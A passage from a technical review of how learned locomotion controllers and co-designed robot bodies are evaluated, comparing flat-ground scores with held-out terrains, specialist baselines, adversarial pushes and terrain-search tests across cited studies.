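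| Task | What the robot does | Stackelberg PPO | BodyGen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler | Crawls over flat ground | 11,048 | 9,099 | 21% |
| Cheetah | Runs over flat ground in a plane | 13,515 | 11,576 | 17% |
| TerrainCrosser | Crosses uneven ground in a plane | 4,488 | 4,103 | 9% |
| Stepper-Regular | Climbs low stairs | 7,215 | 4,686 | 54% |
| Stepper-Hard | Climbs high stairs | 6,004 | 4,685 | 28% |
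| Pusher | Pushes a cube | 3,463 | 2,780 | 25% |

The flat tasks did separate the two methods, so they pose some challenge, even if only a little. Uneven ground did not always separate them more clearly. The gain on TerrainCrosser was smaller than the gain on the flat Crawler task, and smaller than the spread between runs. The size of the design space also seems to matter, since the gains were larger in the tasks where the robot moves in three dimensions.

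Another of their results supports the structural claim more directly. They ran two of the planar tasks, Walker and Glider, allowing up to one, two or three further segments on each part of the body. Final performance was similar under all three limits, although the higher limits allowed more elaborate bodies.

Dai and colleagues describe differences in behaviour from watching the robots and do not measure them. The robots could not sense the stairs ahead, and they learned steady stepping and small hops on low stairs and long jumps on high ones. In Pusher, the bodies from the new method used some limbs to move and others to guide the cube, while the baseline robots mostly drove the cube forward by colliding with it. A flat task without a cube could not have shown this difference in pushing.

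### From flat training to obstacles

Dai and colleagues also tested robots zero-shot among obstacles, using bodies and controllers from the flat Crawler task only. The test environments contained a grid of square obstacles, spaced 16 metres (about four robot widths) apart in the sparse version and 8 metres (about two robot widths) apart in the dense one.

| Test | Stackelberg PPO | BodyGen |
|---|---|---|
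| Flat ground, as in training | 11,048 ± 126 | 9,099 ± 558 |
| Sparse obstacles | 1,790 ± 162 | 1,062 ± 228 |
| Dense obstacles | 1,699 ± 733 | 1,007 ± 157 |

The new method outscored the baseline by about 69% in both obstacle tests, compared with 21% on flat ground. Dai and colleagues interpret this as meaningful robustness, but note that their robots are blind and were not intended for arbitrary new worlds. It is reasonable to conclude that the new method is the more robust of the two, although the spread of 733 on dense obstacles makes that comparison uncertain. The absolute scores are much less encouraging. If the obstacle runs used the same reward and episode length as the flat ones, the new method lost 84% of its return on the sparse course and the baseline lost 88%. The flat-ground scores ranked the two methods correctly but were a very poor guide to how well either would perform among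 obstacles.

The experiment doesn't show why the scores fell so far. It lacks a specialist, meaning a controller trained on the test terrain. A blind robot cannot steer around an obstacle it has not touched, so even a specialist might score far below 11,000, and 1,790 could be a fairly good result. The test also can't separate a bad body from an unprepared controller. Training new controllers for the evolved bodies among the obstacles, as Gupta and colleagues did for their tasks, would show which of the two caused the drop.

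Tests with other disturbances did not reveal the drop. Dai and colleagues pushed the Crawler robots with random forces at every step and, separately, varied the friction of the floor. Their method scored 10,875 under the strongest pushes (6 newtons) and 10,892 under the largest friction changes, both within 2% of its undisturbed score. BodyGen's score fell to 2,816 and 5,063, respectively. Both tests leave the floor flat, so an evaluator who ran only these would have called the robots from Dai and colleagues' method very robust.

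The robots' gains from flat ground were still useful on a new task when training continued there. Dai and colleagues used bodies from Crawler as the starting point for Pusher. The final score rose from 3,463 to 4,823, and the robots passed a return of 2,500 after about 8 million steps instead of 32 million. BodyGen improved even more, from 2,780 to 4,576. This supports starting a search for bodies on flat ground, but it doesn't show that a flat-ground score predicts performance elsewhere.

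### How much of the score comes from the body

A co-design score measures a body and its controller together. Two robots can earn the same return when one has a body that moves well under almost any rhythm and the other depends on a precisely trained network. *Beyond Task Reward* (Zhang, 2026) proposes telling them apart by replacing the trained controller with a very simple one that uses no sensors, then recording how much of the performance remains.

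Zhang's robots are soft bodies on a grid of five by five cells, some of which lengthen and shorten like muscles. The simple controller sends a wave through them:

$$L_i = c + \alpha\sin\left(\phi_0 + k_x x_i + k_y y_i + 2\pi f T\right)$$

Here *L* is the target length of muscle *i*, *T* is the time since the episode began, and *x* and *y* give the muscle's position in the body. The resting length *c* and the amplitude *α* are fixed, which leaves four numbers to choose for each body, whatever its size: the frequency *f*, the starting phase *φ*₀, and *k*ₓ and *k*ᵧ, which determine how the phase changes across the body. For each body, Zhang tries 48 random settings, keeps the best, and averages the result over three such searches.

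Zhang scored 874 evolved bodies with both their trained controllers and a simple wave controller. The trained-controller score explained 39% of the variation in the simple-controller score for walking on flat ground, 33% for carrying a box and 10% for going down stairs. In the clearest example, two flat-ground walkers scored 10.58 and 10.60 with their trained controllers, but with the simple wave one scored 5.93 and the other 2.12. A trained-controller score can therefore hide how much a body depends on its controller, on stairs as well as on flat ground.

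The result depends on the choice of simple controller. If the wave follows the software's numbering of the muscles instead of their positions, the same two walkers score 1.66 and 2.06, and their ranking reverses. Zhang therefore recommends reporting the type of simple controller, the task, the environment and the search budget with every score. A high score also does not indicate robustness, since bodies that Zhang selected for this score tolerated sensor noise, failed muscles or delayed commands no better than bodies selected for the ordinary score.

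The most practical use of the measure is to choose among designs after an ordinary search. Zhang took the designs within 5% of the best score and picked the one that did best under the simple wave. This changed the chosen body in all eight runs that offered a choice and lowered reward by at most 0.10 points. In six of the eight, the new choice also did better under a different wave that was not used in the selection. Building the measure into the search itself was less successful, improving three of five runs when Zhang had set a threshold of four in advance. All of these tests were in simulation.

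### When flat ground is the right test

Testing on flat ground is fair when the claim is only about flat ground. Boekel, Ding and Della Santina (2026), in *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots*, built a four-legged robot with exchangeable leg parts and an adjustable spring at each knee, and looked for the legs that use the least energy per metre. They trained one controller on many leg designs, kept it fixed, and used a search algorithm to choose the best design for each of two tasks. In the inspection task, the robot alternates between walking in a straight line and standing still. In the payload task, it carries two kilograms, about 30% of its own mass, in various directions. They measured energy on flat surfaces because hills or loose soil would have made the designs harder to compare.

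On the real robot, the design chosen for inspection used 18.6% less energy per metre than a standard design with its springs disengaged, and the design chosen for carrying the payload used 35.7% less. Each also saved energy on the other job, but less than the design made for it: 13.5% for the payload design on inspection, and 23.7% for the inspection design with the payload. The choice of body still mattered on this flat floor, whereas the distance reward had made it trivial for the snakes. The body plan was fixed at four legs, energy was part of the objective, and the two jobs called for different leg lengths and springs.

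Boekel and colleagues also compared their method with a simple rhythmic controller optimised together with the legs. In simulation, the simple controller used 4% less energy than their method on the inspection task and about 3% more on the payload task. The saving on inspection is a reason to use the simple controller in a robot that needs to inspect a level factory floor efficiently.

The robot also travelled outdoors over gravel, tall grass, uneven soil and forest debris, including one 17-minute trial without a fall. These trials were a qualitative check of robustness with no reported energy figures, so the measured energy savings apply only to flat floors.

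## Choosing and building held-out terrains

A test beyond flat floors needs a held-out environment, which the developers exclude from training and all tuning and use only for the final test. Success on ground that closely resembles the training ground is weak evidence that a controller generalises, and the test is uninformative if no robot of that size could cross the ground.

### From changed physics to real hillsides

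The table lists common tests, roughly from mild to severe, though a hard shove can be worse than a low step.

| Test | Ability it requires | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Changed friction, mass or motor strength | Moving a body that responds differently to commands | A gait that works only with one set of physics settings |
| Pushes | Regaining balance | No recovery outside the normal stride |
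| Slopes and rough ground | Adjusting posture and foot height at each step | Reliance on a level floor |
| Stairs | Lifting the feet over edges and landing on treads | Tripping |
| Gaps, beams and stepping stones | Finding footholds in advance and hitting them | Stepping into empty space |
| Obstacles to avoid or climb | Choosing between going round and going over | Climbing the wrong thing, or getting stuck |
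| Combined courses | Changing from one skill to another on the move | Falls between skills |
| Real outdoor ground | Coping with poor sensor readings and with soft, slippery or loose surfaces | Dependence on things that were true only in the simulator |

Changing a physics setting is the easiest test to build, because the floor can stay flat. Whether the new setting is outside the training range depends on the controller. *Barkour* (Caluwaerts, Iscen and colleagues, 2023) varied ground friction between 0.5 and 1.25 when training its four-legged robot. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (Zhang, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) varied it between 0.3 and 1.0. A test at a friction of 0.4 would be an extrapolation for the Barkour controllers, but not for those of Zhang, Klemm and colleagues. Weakening or slowing the simulated motors is a related test,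 which might have revealed that the real motors could not follow the rapid commands of Raffin and colleagues' fast controller.

Slopes and gently rough ground tilt or raise each foothold but offer support everywhere, so a blind controller can often manage them. In *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations*, Castillo, Lodha and Hereid (2025) trained controllers for the two-legged robot Digit that receive a compressed height map of the ground ahead. They compared these with a version whose map always showed flat ground. That version still handled hills and slopes, but on stairs and fields of square steps it often tripped over an edge and fell. Stairs are therefore a better test than hills of whether a controller uses its view of the ground, although the paper cites an earlier blind controller that climbed whole flights.

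On gaps, beams and stepping stones, much of the ground gives no support, so the robot has to find its next foothold before it steps. For this it needs a perceptive controller, which also receives a map or image of the ground ahead. If the floor of the pit lies just below the stones, a robot can walk along it and be counted as successful without using the stones. To discourage this in training, Zhang, Klemm and colleagues put a floor 0.35 to 1.5 metres below the stones and beams, and in half of the terrains the floor appeared on the robot's map but was not solid. The same method would work in a test.

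A robot may need to use its knees as well as its feet to climb an obstacle, and its controller has to judge the obstacle's shape from a partial view. On a course with both obstacles and platforms, the robot of Zhang, Klemm and colleagues failed mostly by trying to climb obstacles that it should have walked around. Courses that join several kinds of ground also test transitions between skills, which is where the same robot had most of its failures on unseen terrain. In one example, it had to slow down on narrow supports and then start to climb while keeping its hind feet on them.

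Outdoor ground also makes the robot's own measurements less accurate. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the robot's estimate of its tilt was at times wrong by almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor, and notes that such errors grow on uneven or slippery surfaces. Tall grass and snow hide the ground from cameras, and Zhang, Klemm and colleagues did not design their controllers for either. No two outdoor walks are the same, so outdoor trials work well as a final check but poorly for comparing controllers.

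### Three ways a terrain can be new

A terrain can be new because one of its measurements falls outside the training range, because its type did not appear in training, or because it combines familiar types in a way that training did not.

It is easy to overstate how far a test extends the training range. Castillo and colleagues trained Digit on random stairs, hills, slopes and square steps, and drew the terrains for their main test from the same ranges. They then ran a further test with wider ranges and reported raising the upper bounds by 20%, but the upper bounds they published rise by only 10%. For example, the tallest stair goes from 25 to 27.5 centimetres. The lower bounds also move, with the lowest stair dropping from 5 to 2.5 centimetres, so the 20% may count the change at both ends.

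Widening a training range at both ends makes a weaker test of generalisation, because the test still includes terrain from the original range. For the square steps, the maximum step height ran from 15 to 25 centimetres in training and from 12.5 to 27.5 in the extended test. If the test drew evenly from that range, only one terrain in six had a higher maximum than training allowed, and two in three had a maximum from the training range. Success stayed high on square steps and hills and fell slightly on stairs and slopes, but much of that success may have come on terrain like that used in training. Drawing only from the added range between 25 and 27.5 centimetres would show more clearly whether the controller can handle higher steps. The evaluator could then keep raising the limit until the controller fails.

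Zhang, Klemm and colleagues built four test terrains that cover the other kinds of novelty and did not appear in training. They trained a controller for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, on twelve types of simple terrain in three groups: dense ground such as stairs and boxes, platforms and pits to climb, and sparse ground such as gaps, beams and stepping stones. A network called AME-2 gives more weight to the parts of the height map that matter for the next contacts.

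| Terrain | What it contains | What is new | Why they chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | Irregular stepping stones | Stones overlap and leave uneven gaps; in training each had its own grid cell | To test sparse footholds in a less regular layout |
| Test 2 | Stepping stones, rotated parallel beams and a high platform | The combination | To test whether the robot stays stable on sparse ground and while climbing from it |
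| Test 3 | A large obstacle, a climb, a gap, another large obstacle and a descent | The combination, and obstacles larger than any in training | To test switching between avoiding, climbing and jumping |
| Test 4 | A realistic model of debris | The type of terrain | To test climbing over rubble where a foot can get stuck |

Testing on four separate terrains helps to locate a weakness. An earlier version of the map network did well on Test 1 but struggled on the other three, which a suite made only of stepping stones would not have revealed. The components of Test 2 also appear separately in training, where the controllers succeeded reliably, so a failure on Test 2 points to the combination. Test 3 is harder to interpret because it changes both the sequence and the size of the obstacles, and either could cause a failure. A version with obstacles of the training size would separate the two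 effects.

### Suites that other researchers can reuse

The BipedalWalker suite takes little compute. Its robot is a simulated two-legged body that moves in a vertical plane and detects the terrain with distance sensors. The standard environment has gentle slopes, and a "hardcore" version mixes stairs, pits, stumps and rough ground. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) added four environments, each with only one of those difficulties. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) lists the fixed settings and the largest values that training could reach, in the simulator's own units.

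| Environment | Test setting | Largest value in training |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs | Height 2, five steps | Height 5, nine steps |
| PitGap | Gap of 5 | Gap of 10 |
| Stump | Height 2 | Height 5 |
| Roughness | 5 | 10 |

Liu and Chen generate 128 terrains per environment from different seeds and run one episode on each. A walker usually earns more than 300 points for crossing the whole terrain and loses 100 for falling, and Liu and Chen count a terrain as solved at 230 points. *TRACED* (2025) uses the same environments and also reports that the stumps vary in width between 1 and 2 units.

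All of these settings lie inside the training range, so the suite tests whether a walker has mastered each difficulty separately, not whether it can extrapolate. However, several training methods begin with easy terrain and increase the difficulty as the walker improves, so a walker may never have practised on a gap of 5 even though the range allows 10. To know how new a test is, an evaluator has to record the terrains that training actually used.

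Barkour is a physical course for small four-legged robots, modelled on dog agility competitions. In an area of 5 by 5 metres, the robot starts on a table, weaves between poles, climbs over an A-frame with 30-degree sides, jumps over a half-metre board and finishes on another table. The score is

$$R = 1 - 0.01\,s - 0.1\,n$$

where *s* is the number of full seconds over the allotted time and *n* is the number of obstacles that the robot failed or skipped. The allotted time is 10.64 seconds, which comes from a nominal path of 18 metres at 1.69 metres per second. In one run, the robot cleared every obstacle in 20.4 seconds and scored 0.91. Two small dogs finished in about 9 seconds and scored 1.

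A single overall score doesn't show why a robot scored low. A robot that clears every obstacle in 30 seconds scores 0.81, and so does one that takes 20.4 seconds and fails the jump. Caluwaerts and colleagues therefore also report results for each obstacle. Their robot succeeded every time on the poles and the A-frame but in only 38% of its jumps. The obstacles require different abilities. When they trained one controller by reinforcement learning on all the terrain types together, it managed the starting table and the poles but not the A-frame or the jump.

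The developers had trained a separate controller for each main skill, so the standard course was not held-out terrain for these robots. The training slopes for the A-frame controller, for example, went up to 33 degrees. The real course did test whether skills learned in simulation worked on hardware. To test a new combination, Caluwaerts and colleagues rearranged the obstacles and ran a single network trained to imitate the separate controllers. The robot climbed the A-frame from the opposite end and made the jump in a different place. It still relied on a motion-capture system to track its position and a hand-written program to guide it through waypoints.

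### Terrain written by a language model

Hand-built suites contain only the terrains that somebody thought of. Some recent systems use a language model to write new ones. *FCTS* (2026) describes Eurekaverse, in which the model writes short programs that build terrains. Eurekaverse trains controllers on these terrains, then uses the best controller and its terrains to guide the next round. *FCTS* itself bases each new terrain on the current controller's specific failures instead of its overall score. It also returns to earlier terrains during training so that the controller doesn't get worse on them.

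These systems generate terrain for training, but an evaluator could use the same approach to build a test. The test generator should be one that was not used in training, because a controller trained on thousands of terrains from one generator has an advantage on new terrains from it, even if none of them appeared in training.

### Errors in building the test

Test terrain can leak into training through parts of the system other than the controller. Many perceptive robots use a separate network, also trained on terrain, to turn camera images into a map. If that training terrain includes the test ground, the robot gets an accurate map there that it would not get elsewhere. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues tested their robot on a real parkour course that they say was new to both the controller and the mapping network. Developers can also leak a test terrain by tuning on it, because choosing the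 version that scores best there fits the system to that terrain.

Test terrain can also be easier than the training terrain. *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (2026) presents a controller that adapts human movements to uneven ground. The controller completed 94% of 1,650 simulated terrain trials, but the test slopes reached only 13.5 degrees, compared with 30 in training, and the test left out stepping stones and other sparse supports. The paper acknowledges these differences, which mean that the 94% covers only the easier part of the training terrain.

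Some held-out terrains may be impossible to cross. Liu and Chen drew 1,000 terrains at random from the whole BipedalWalker range, and their best walkers solved 11% of them. When they lowered the limits, for example cutting the maximum gap from 10 to 6, the same method solved 54.5%. They call the smaller range solvable, but nobody has shown which of the remaining 45.5% a walker could cross. Training a specialist controller on each of these terrains would help, because any terrain the specialist crosses must be possible. A terrain the specialist fails to cross may still be possible.

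Terrain also has to suit the size of the robot. *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) tested a small robot with legs about 6 centimetres long, using a rolling controller trained on flat ground. The robot rolled steadily over bumps of up to 1 centimetre, succeeded about a quarter of the time at 1.25 to 1.5 centimetres, and failed on anything rougher. ANYmal-D trains on bumps of up to 20 centimetres. *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* gives heights as a fraction of leg length, which makes such results comparable. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues likewise set separate limits for each robot, with a highest climb in training of 1 metre for ANYmal-D and 48 centimetres for TRON1, a smaller two-legged robot.

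Stepping stones are a poor test for a blind controller because it cannot see where the stones are, so a fall is weak evidence of a problem with its balance or gait. Blind controllers can gather some information by touch. In *LoComposition* (2026), one trained to save energy learned to hold out a front leg and feel for the ground, but this was less reliable than planning its steps. A blind controller is still a useful baseline for a perceptive one on stepping stones, because the difference in their performance measures how much seeing the ground helps.

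### When the test itself is overfitted

Controllers can overfit to any finite set of terrains, even without being trained on it. Once a suite is public, researchers keep the designs that score well on it and drop the others. After enough rounds, a high score may reflect how well a design suits the suite's particular gaps and stairs.

Choosing a design by its test score inflates that score, but the size of the effect varies. Liu and Chen compared five settings of their own training method on the BipedalWalker suite. Average returns ranged from 217 to 246, while the older method from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reached 152. Even if they had chosen their best setting by its test score, that choice could not explain so large a lead. A 10-point lead would be much less convincing. A second test that played no part in any choice gives further protection. Zhang, Klemm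 and colleagues compared many designs on their four simulated terrains, which makes their trials on real courses more valuable.

Another response is to run a new search for failures on each controller. Shi and colleagues trained a second neural network, the adversary, to make the robot fall. The adversary loses points for every step the robot stays up, and gains them for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its motors. Another penalty keeps the disturbances smooth, because without it the adversary switches rapidly between extremes, which real disturbances rarely do.

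Shi and colleagues first attacked a simple blind controller that was walking on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. Four standard push tests, including random pushes every two seconds and short impacts, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The adversary, with the same limit of 100 newtons in each direction, made the robot fall every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot with joysticks, and three succeeded. The standard tests were accurate for random pushes, since a failure rate above 0.3% would very probably have produced at least one fall in 1,000 trials, but they could not find the rare sequences of pushes that bring the robot down.

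Shi and colleagues next attacked a perceptive controller that a team had used on a mission in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition held in real underground environments. They limited the adversary to realistic disturbances: errors of up to 3 degrees in the tilt reading, forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet, and moderate changes to the steering commands. No single kind of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did. The attack on tilt readings and commands also worked on the real robot, but stopped working when they limited the tilt error to 2 degrees. In simulation, the adversary also used the terrain, turning the robot into position at the edge of some stairs before making it fall.

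A controller can overfit to a fixed set of attacks, as it can to any other test. Shi and colleagues retrained the blind controller against an adversary that could push sideways in only one direction. A new adversary that could push both ways soon made it fall again, mostly with pushes from the side that the retraining had left out. They retrained the stronger controller with 5% of the disturbances coming from the adversary, and newly trained adversaries could not topple it even with tilt errors of 5 degrees. Withstanding new adversaries is better evidence of robustness than surviving the original attack, because each new adversary learned to attack the retrained controller.

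Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025), in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, search for difficult ground instead of difficult pushes. Each terrain combines eight bumps or hollows, and eight numbers describe the position, width, steepness, rotation and height of each one. The search runs the controller 20 times on a terrain *S* and gives the terrain a score:

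$$f(S) = \sum_j \text{mean}(p_j) - \sum_j \text{std}(p_j) - 2u$$

The *p*'s are penalties for five faults: drifting off the commanded speed forwards or sideways, turning wrongly, stumbling and landing hard. Subtracting the standard deviation favours terrains on which the robot fails in the same way every time. *u* is the share of runs in which the robot's body does not collide with the ground, but is set to zero if no run had a collision. The search groups terrains by their mixture of faults and keeps the highest-scoring terrain in each group, which produces many different failures.

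For Cassie, a two-legged robot, the search found 930 terrains. One of them showed that the robot always veered to one side on a narrow platform of a particular width, which hand-built tests could easily have missed. For ANYmal, a controller trained only on hand-built terrain succeeded in 97.1% of runs on new hand-built terrain and 59.8% of runs on terrains from the search. The 59.8% is not a forecast for real ground, because the search selected terrains on which an earlier version of the same controller did badly, and Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues warn that some may be unrealistic or impossible to cross.

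They then trained a version of the controller on a mixture of hand-built terrains and terrains from the search. It succeeded in 91.4% of runs on other terrains from the same search. Since those terrains may resemble the ones in training, they also tested it on difficult terrains with randomly chosen shapes. It succeeded in 97.6% of those runs, compared with 86.5% for the controller trained only on hand-built terrain. A third version, trained on such random terrains instead, reached 95.4%, so most of the gain on random terrain did not depend on the search.

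## Running the test: what controllers do on unseen ground

A controller can score lower on unseen ground because it does not generalise, or because the ground is harder and any controller would score lower there. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs the controller's scores on its training ground and on the unseen ground, plus the score of a specialist, a controller trained on the unseen ground and tested there. The specialist should have the same body, learning algorithm, network and amount of training, so that only the training ground differs.

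Let *R* with the subscript F→U be the average return of controllers trained on flat ground (F) and tested on uneven ground (U). The drop in return then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{R_{F\to F}-R_{F\to U}}_{\text{total drop}} = \underbrace{\left(R_{F\to F}-R_{U\to U}\right)}_{\text{harder ground}} + \underbrace{\left(R_{U\to U}-R_{F\to U}\right)}_{\text{shortfall from specialist}}$$

Only the shortfall from the specialist is evidence of failed generalisation.

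### Six legs on uneven ground

All of these numbers come from *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for a Distributed and Adaptive Locomotion Controller* (Schilling, Konen and colleagues, 2020), which used a simulated six-legged robot with 18 joints and a body 26 centimetres long. Its controllers are blind, and the return measures average forward speed over an episode of about 41 seconds. One design uses a single network for the whole body. The other, modelled on insects, uses six small networks, one per leg, and each receives readings only of its own leg, the two neighbouring legs and the body's orientation.

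Fifteen controllers of each design trained on flat ground, and another 15 of each trained on uneven ground with heights of up to 10 centimetres. Every controller then ran 100 episodes on each kind of ground. The table gives average returns, with the standard deviation across each set of 15 controllers.

| Design | Trained on | Tested on flat ground | Tested on uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network per leg | Flat | 657 ± 68 | 398 ± 84 |
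| One network per leg | Uneven | 493 ± 79 | 424 ± 40 |
| Single network | Flat | 547 ± 131 | 334 ± 113 |
| Single network | Uneven | 442 ± 48 | 382 ± 51 |

On uneven ground, the flat-trained controllers with one network per leg lost 259 points of return, or 39%. Most of that loss, 233 points, reflects the ground rather than a failure to generalise, since the specialists were slower there too and reached only 424. The remaining 26-point shortfall from the specialists was not statistically significant. The single-network controllers lost 213 points, of which 48 were a shortfall from their specialists, also not significant. With 15 controllers per group, a true shortfall of about 75 points for the per-leg design would still fit the data, but one close to 259 would not.

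However, the flat-trained controllers' returns on uneven ground varied about twice as much as the specialists', so some flat-trained controllers probably did much worse than their group's average.

Comparison with a specialist also matters when the unseen ground is easier. Controllers trained on uneven ground scored 493 on flat ground, 164 points (25%) below the 657 scored by flat-ground specialists. This was the clearest failure to generalise in the study, but the usual generalisation gap makes it look like a success. The gap is negative because the same controllers scored only 424 on the uneven ground they were trained on. Schilling and colleagues suggest that the controllers had settled on a speed suited to bumps and kept to it on flat ground.

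If uneven ground slows learning, a specialist given the same amount of training as the flat-trained controller may still be undertrained, which can hide the flat-trained controller's shortfall. Schilling and colleagues describe checking that training had levelled off on flat ground, but don't report the same check for uneven ground. Still, even an imperfect specialist would have helped to explain why Dai and colleagues' flat-trained robots did so badly among obstacles.

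### What varied training adds

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, compared flat training with varied training. For both a two-legged walker that moves in a plane and a four-legged robot, they trained some controllers on a flat course and others on a course of hurdles that changed in every episode. They then changed the friction, added rubble, changed the strength of the motors or tilted the ground, without giving the controllers any information about these changes.

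Heess and colleagues report a trend towards greater robustness after training on hurdles, with a notable advantage in some cases. The evidence is weaker than the paper's influence might suggest. They compared representative controllers instead of averaging over many training runs, and they rescaled the returns separately for each condition, so the results don't show how hard each condition was. They also included no specialist for slopes or rubble. Still, the finding that training on hurdles helps in other conditions suggests that the controllers learned more than how to jump.

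Training on simple, varied terrain can also prepare a robot for ground that a simulator cannot reproduce. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) describes a blind controller for ANYmal that was trained in simulation on rigid hills and steps. As the controller improved, the training procedure kept choosing terrain that was moderately difficult for it. On real robots, the controller crossed mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water with no further tuning. It also completed four 60-minute missions in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge without a failure.

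Lee and colleagues also tested their controller on single steps, with ten trials at each height. With a 10-kilogram load, which was 22.7% of the robot's weight and absent from training, the robot could still cross steps of up to 13.4 centimetres, while the team's previous controller could not cross any. That controller was model-based and did not come from the same learning process, so the comparison shows that the new system was better, but not how much of the improvement came from training on varied terrain. Testing the same network trained only on flat ground would have measured that.

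Varied training does not make every kind of network generalise. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues trained three types of network on the same twelve terrains, then tested them on the four unseen terrains described in the previous section. All three did well on the training terrains. On the unseen ones, the AME-2 network succeeded reliably, but a mixture of experts, which blends the outputs of several smaller networks, generalised very little.

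A modular controller of this kind did help the evolved robots of Wang and colleagues, but those robots were tested on the same type of ground they trained on. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues do use a mixture of experts for the network that estimates future reward during training, because it fits well and that network never has to work on new terrain.

No specialists were trained for the four unseen terrains. This matters less here because AME-2's success shows that the robot can cross them, so the mixture of experts did not fail because the terrain was impossible.

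The same pattern appeared in the robot's mapping network. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues scored maps with an error measure that covers both the estimated heights and their stated uncertainty, where lower is better. A network with memory, trained only on the locomotion terrains, scored better than their own method on all three groups of training terrain. On sparse ground, for example, it scored −0.101 against 0.020. Averaged over the unseen terrains, it scored worse, at 0.085 against 0.046.

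They had also trained their method on random shapes, including many that no robot could cross. Without those shapes, its error on the unseen terrains rose to 0.088, so for mapping, more variety in training did improve results on unseen ground.

### When varied training falls short

*Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants* (Crowley, Cole and colleagues, 2025) found much less benefit from variety. The tests came from developmental psychology, where researchers watch infants deal with slopes, drop-offs, gaps and narrow bridges. Each controller for the simulated Cassie robot combined a blind network, trained on flat ground and then kept fixed, with a second network that received a height map and learned to correct the blind network's commands.

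The corrections came from four kinds of training. Standard training used mostly blocks, stairs and ridges. Multi-test training used the four test obstacles in equal shares, and combined training mixed these with the standard terrain. Single-test training used only one of the test obstacles, producing a specialist for each obstacle.

Crowley and colleagues tested each controller at 101 difficulty levels per obstacle, with 50 trials at each level. Slopes ran from 0 to 90 degrees downhill, drop-offs from 0 to 1.5 metres and gaps from 0 to 1 metre, while bridges narrowed from 1.02 metres to 2 centimetres. Testing across the full range shows where each controller starts to fail, without having to guess in advance which difficulty will separate the controllers. The hardest levels, such as a vertical slope, are impossible to walk, and the specialist's curve gives an estimate of where the walkable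 levels end.

The specialists had the highest success rates on every obstacle. All the varied controllers did better than the flat-trained blind controller on slopes and drop-offs, but none did better on gaps. On bridges, the blind controller and all the varied controllers had success rates below 78%, even at the easiest level, where the bridge was over a metre wide.

The multi-test controllers had practised on gaps and still did no better, so a failure to transfer from blocks and stairs to gaps cannot be the whole explanation. They had also practised each obstacle more than the specialists, with 27,500 training iterations against 20,000. Crowley and colleagues suggest that practising many things interfered with learning the best strategy for each, or that the controllers needed longer training or a larger network.

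For most of these obstacles, adding the test ground to the training barely raised success, so the general controller's shortfall against the specialist was not mainly due to unseen ground. An evaluator who compared it only with a specialist would blame the whole shortfall on unseen ground. It is therefore useful to also test a controller trained on everything, including the test ground, to measure how far a general controller falls short of a specialist even when nothing is new.

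The result may also depend on the task's design. Every controller built on the same fixed flat-ground network, and in the obstacle training the robot always received the command to walk straight ahead at 0.8 metres per second. The reward penalised any other speed, so Cassie would have lost reward by slowing down before a steep slope the way an infant does.

### Controllers trained only on flat ground

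Some controllers that have never trained on rough ground cope with it well. In *Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022), a controller for Go1, a small four-legged robot, trained only on a flat floor, though with varied friction, load and motor strength. Besides the desired speed, it receives eight numbers that set the timing of the feet, the stepping frequency, the height and pitch of the body, the width of the stance and how high the feet swing. For comparison, Margolis and Agrawal trained a "gait-free" controller in the same way but without these eight numbers, so it learned one way of walking.

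They tested both in simulation on randomly placed platforms up to 16 centimetres high. Survival is the average share of a ten-second episode that the robot completed, and speed tracking is the share of the maximum reward it earned for following the commanded velocity. On flat ground, the robot completed the full episode with every controller.

| Gait | Survival on platforms | Speed tracking on flat ground | Speed tracking on platforms |
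|---|---|---|---|
| Trotting (diagonal legs together) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Pacing (legs on one side together) | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Pronking (all four legs together) | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Bounding (front pair, then back pair) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Gait-free | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

The gait-free controller tracked speed best on flat ground, but on the platforms pronking tracked speed better and trotting kept the robot up longer. The differences are modest, with the best gait adding five percentage points of survival. The gait-free controller's survival score of 0.83 may be more surprising, since it had not practised on platforms and had no help with its gait.

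On the real robot, a human pilot adjusted the gait during the run. With a high foot swing, the robot climbed kerbs and stairs smoothly, whereas earlier blind controllers had typically tripped before lifting the foot. The pilot also took it through thick bushes. These are successes for a network trained on a flat floor, but they also depended on a person who could see the terrain. Trying several gaits on the test platforms and then choosing the best is also a form of tuning on the test. A strict held-out test would fix the gait beforehand, or let a second program choose it using only training terrain. The gait instructions also lowered performance in flat-ground sprinting.

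In a more recent two-legged case, Ghansah, An and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, trained a controller for the G1 humanoid entirely on flat ground. They first trained a motion generator in a simplified model that treats the robot's mass as one rigid block, then trained a second network to follow the generated motions with the full simulated body. The real robot ran over sloping, uneven grass and hopped on one leg over sand. These demonstrations show that training on flat ground can be enough for such terrain. Ghansah and colleagues report no success rates and leave comparisons with other controllers to future work, so it is unclear how often the robot would fall or whether a controller trained on rough terrain would do better.

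### Whose stair data?

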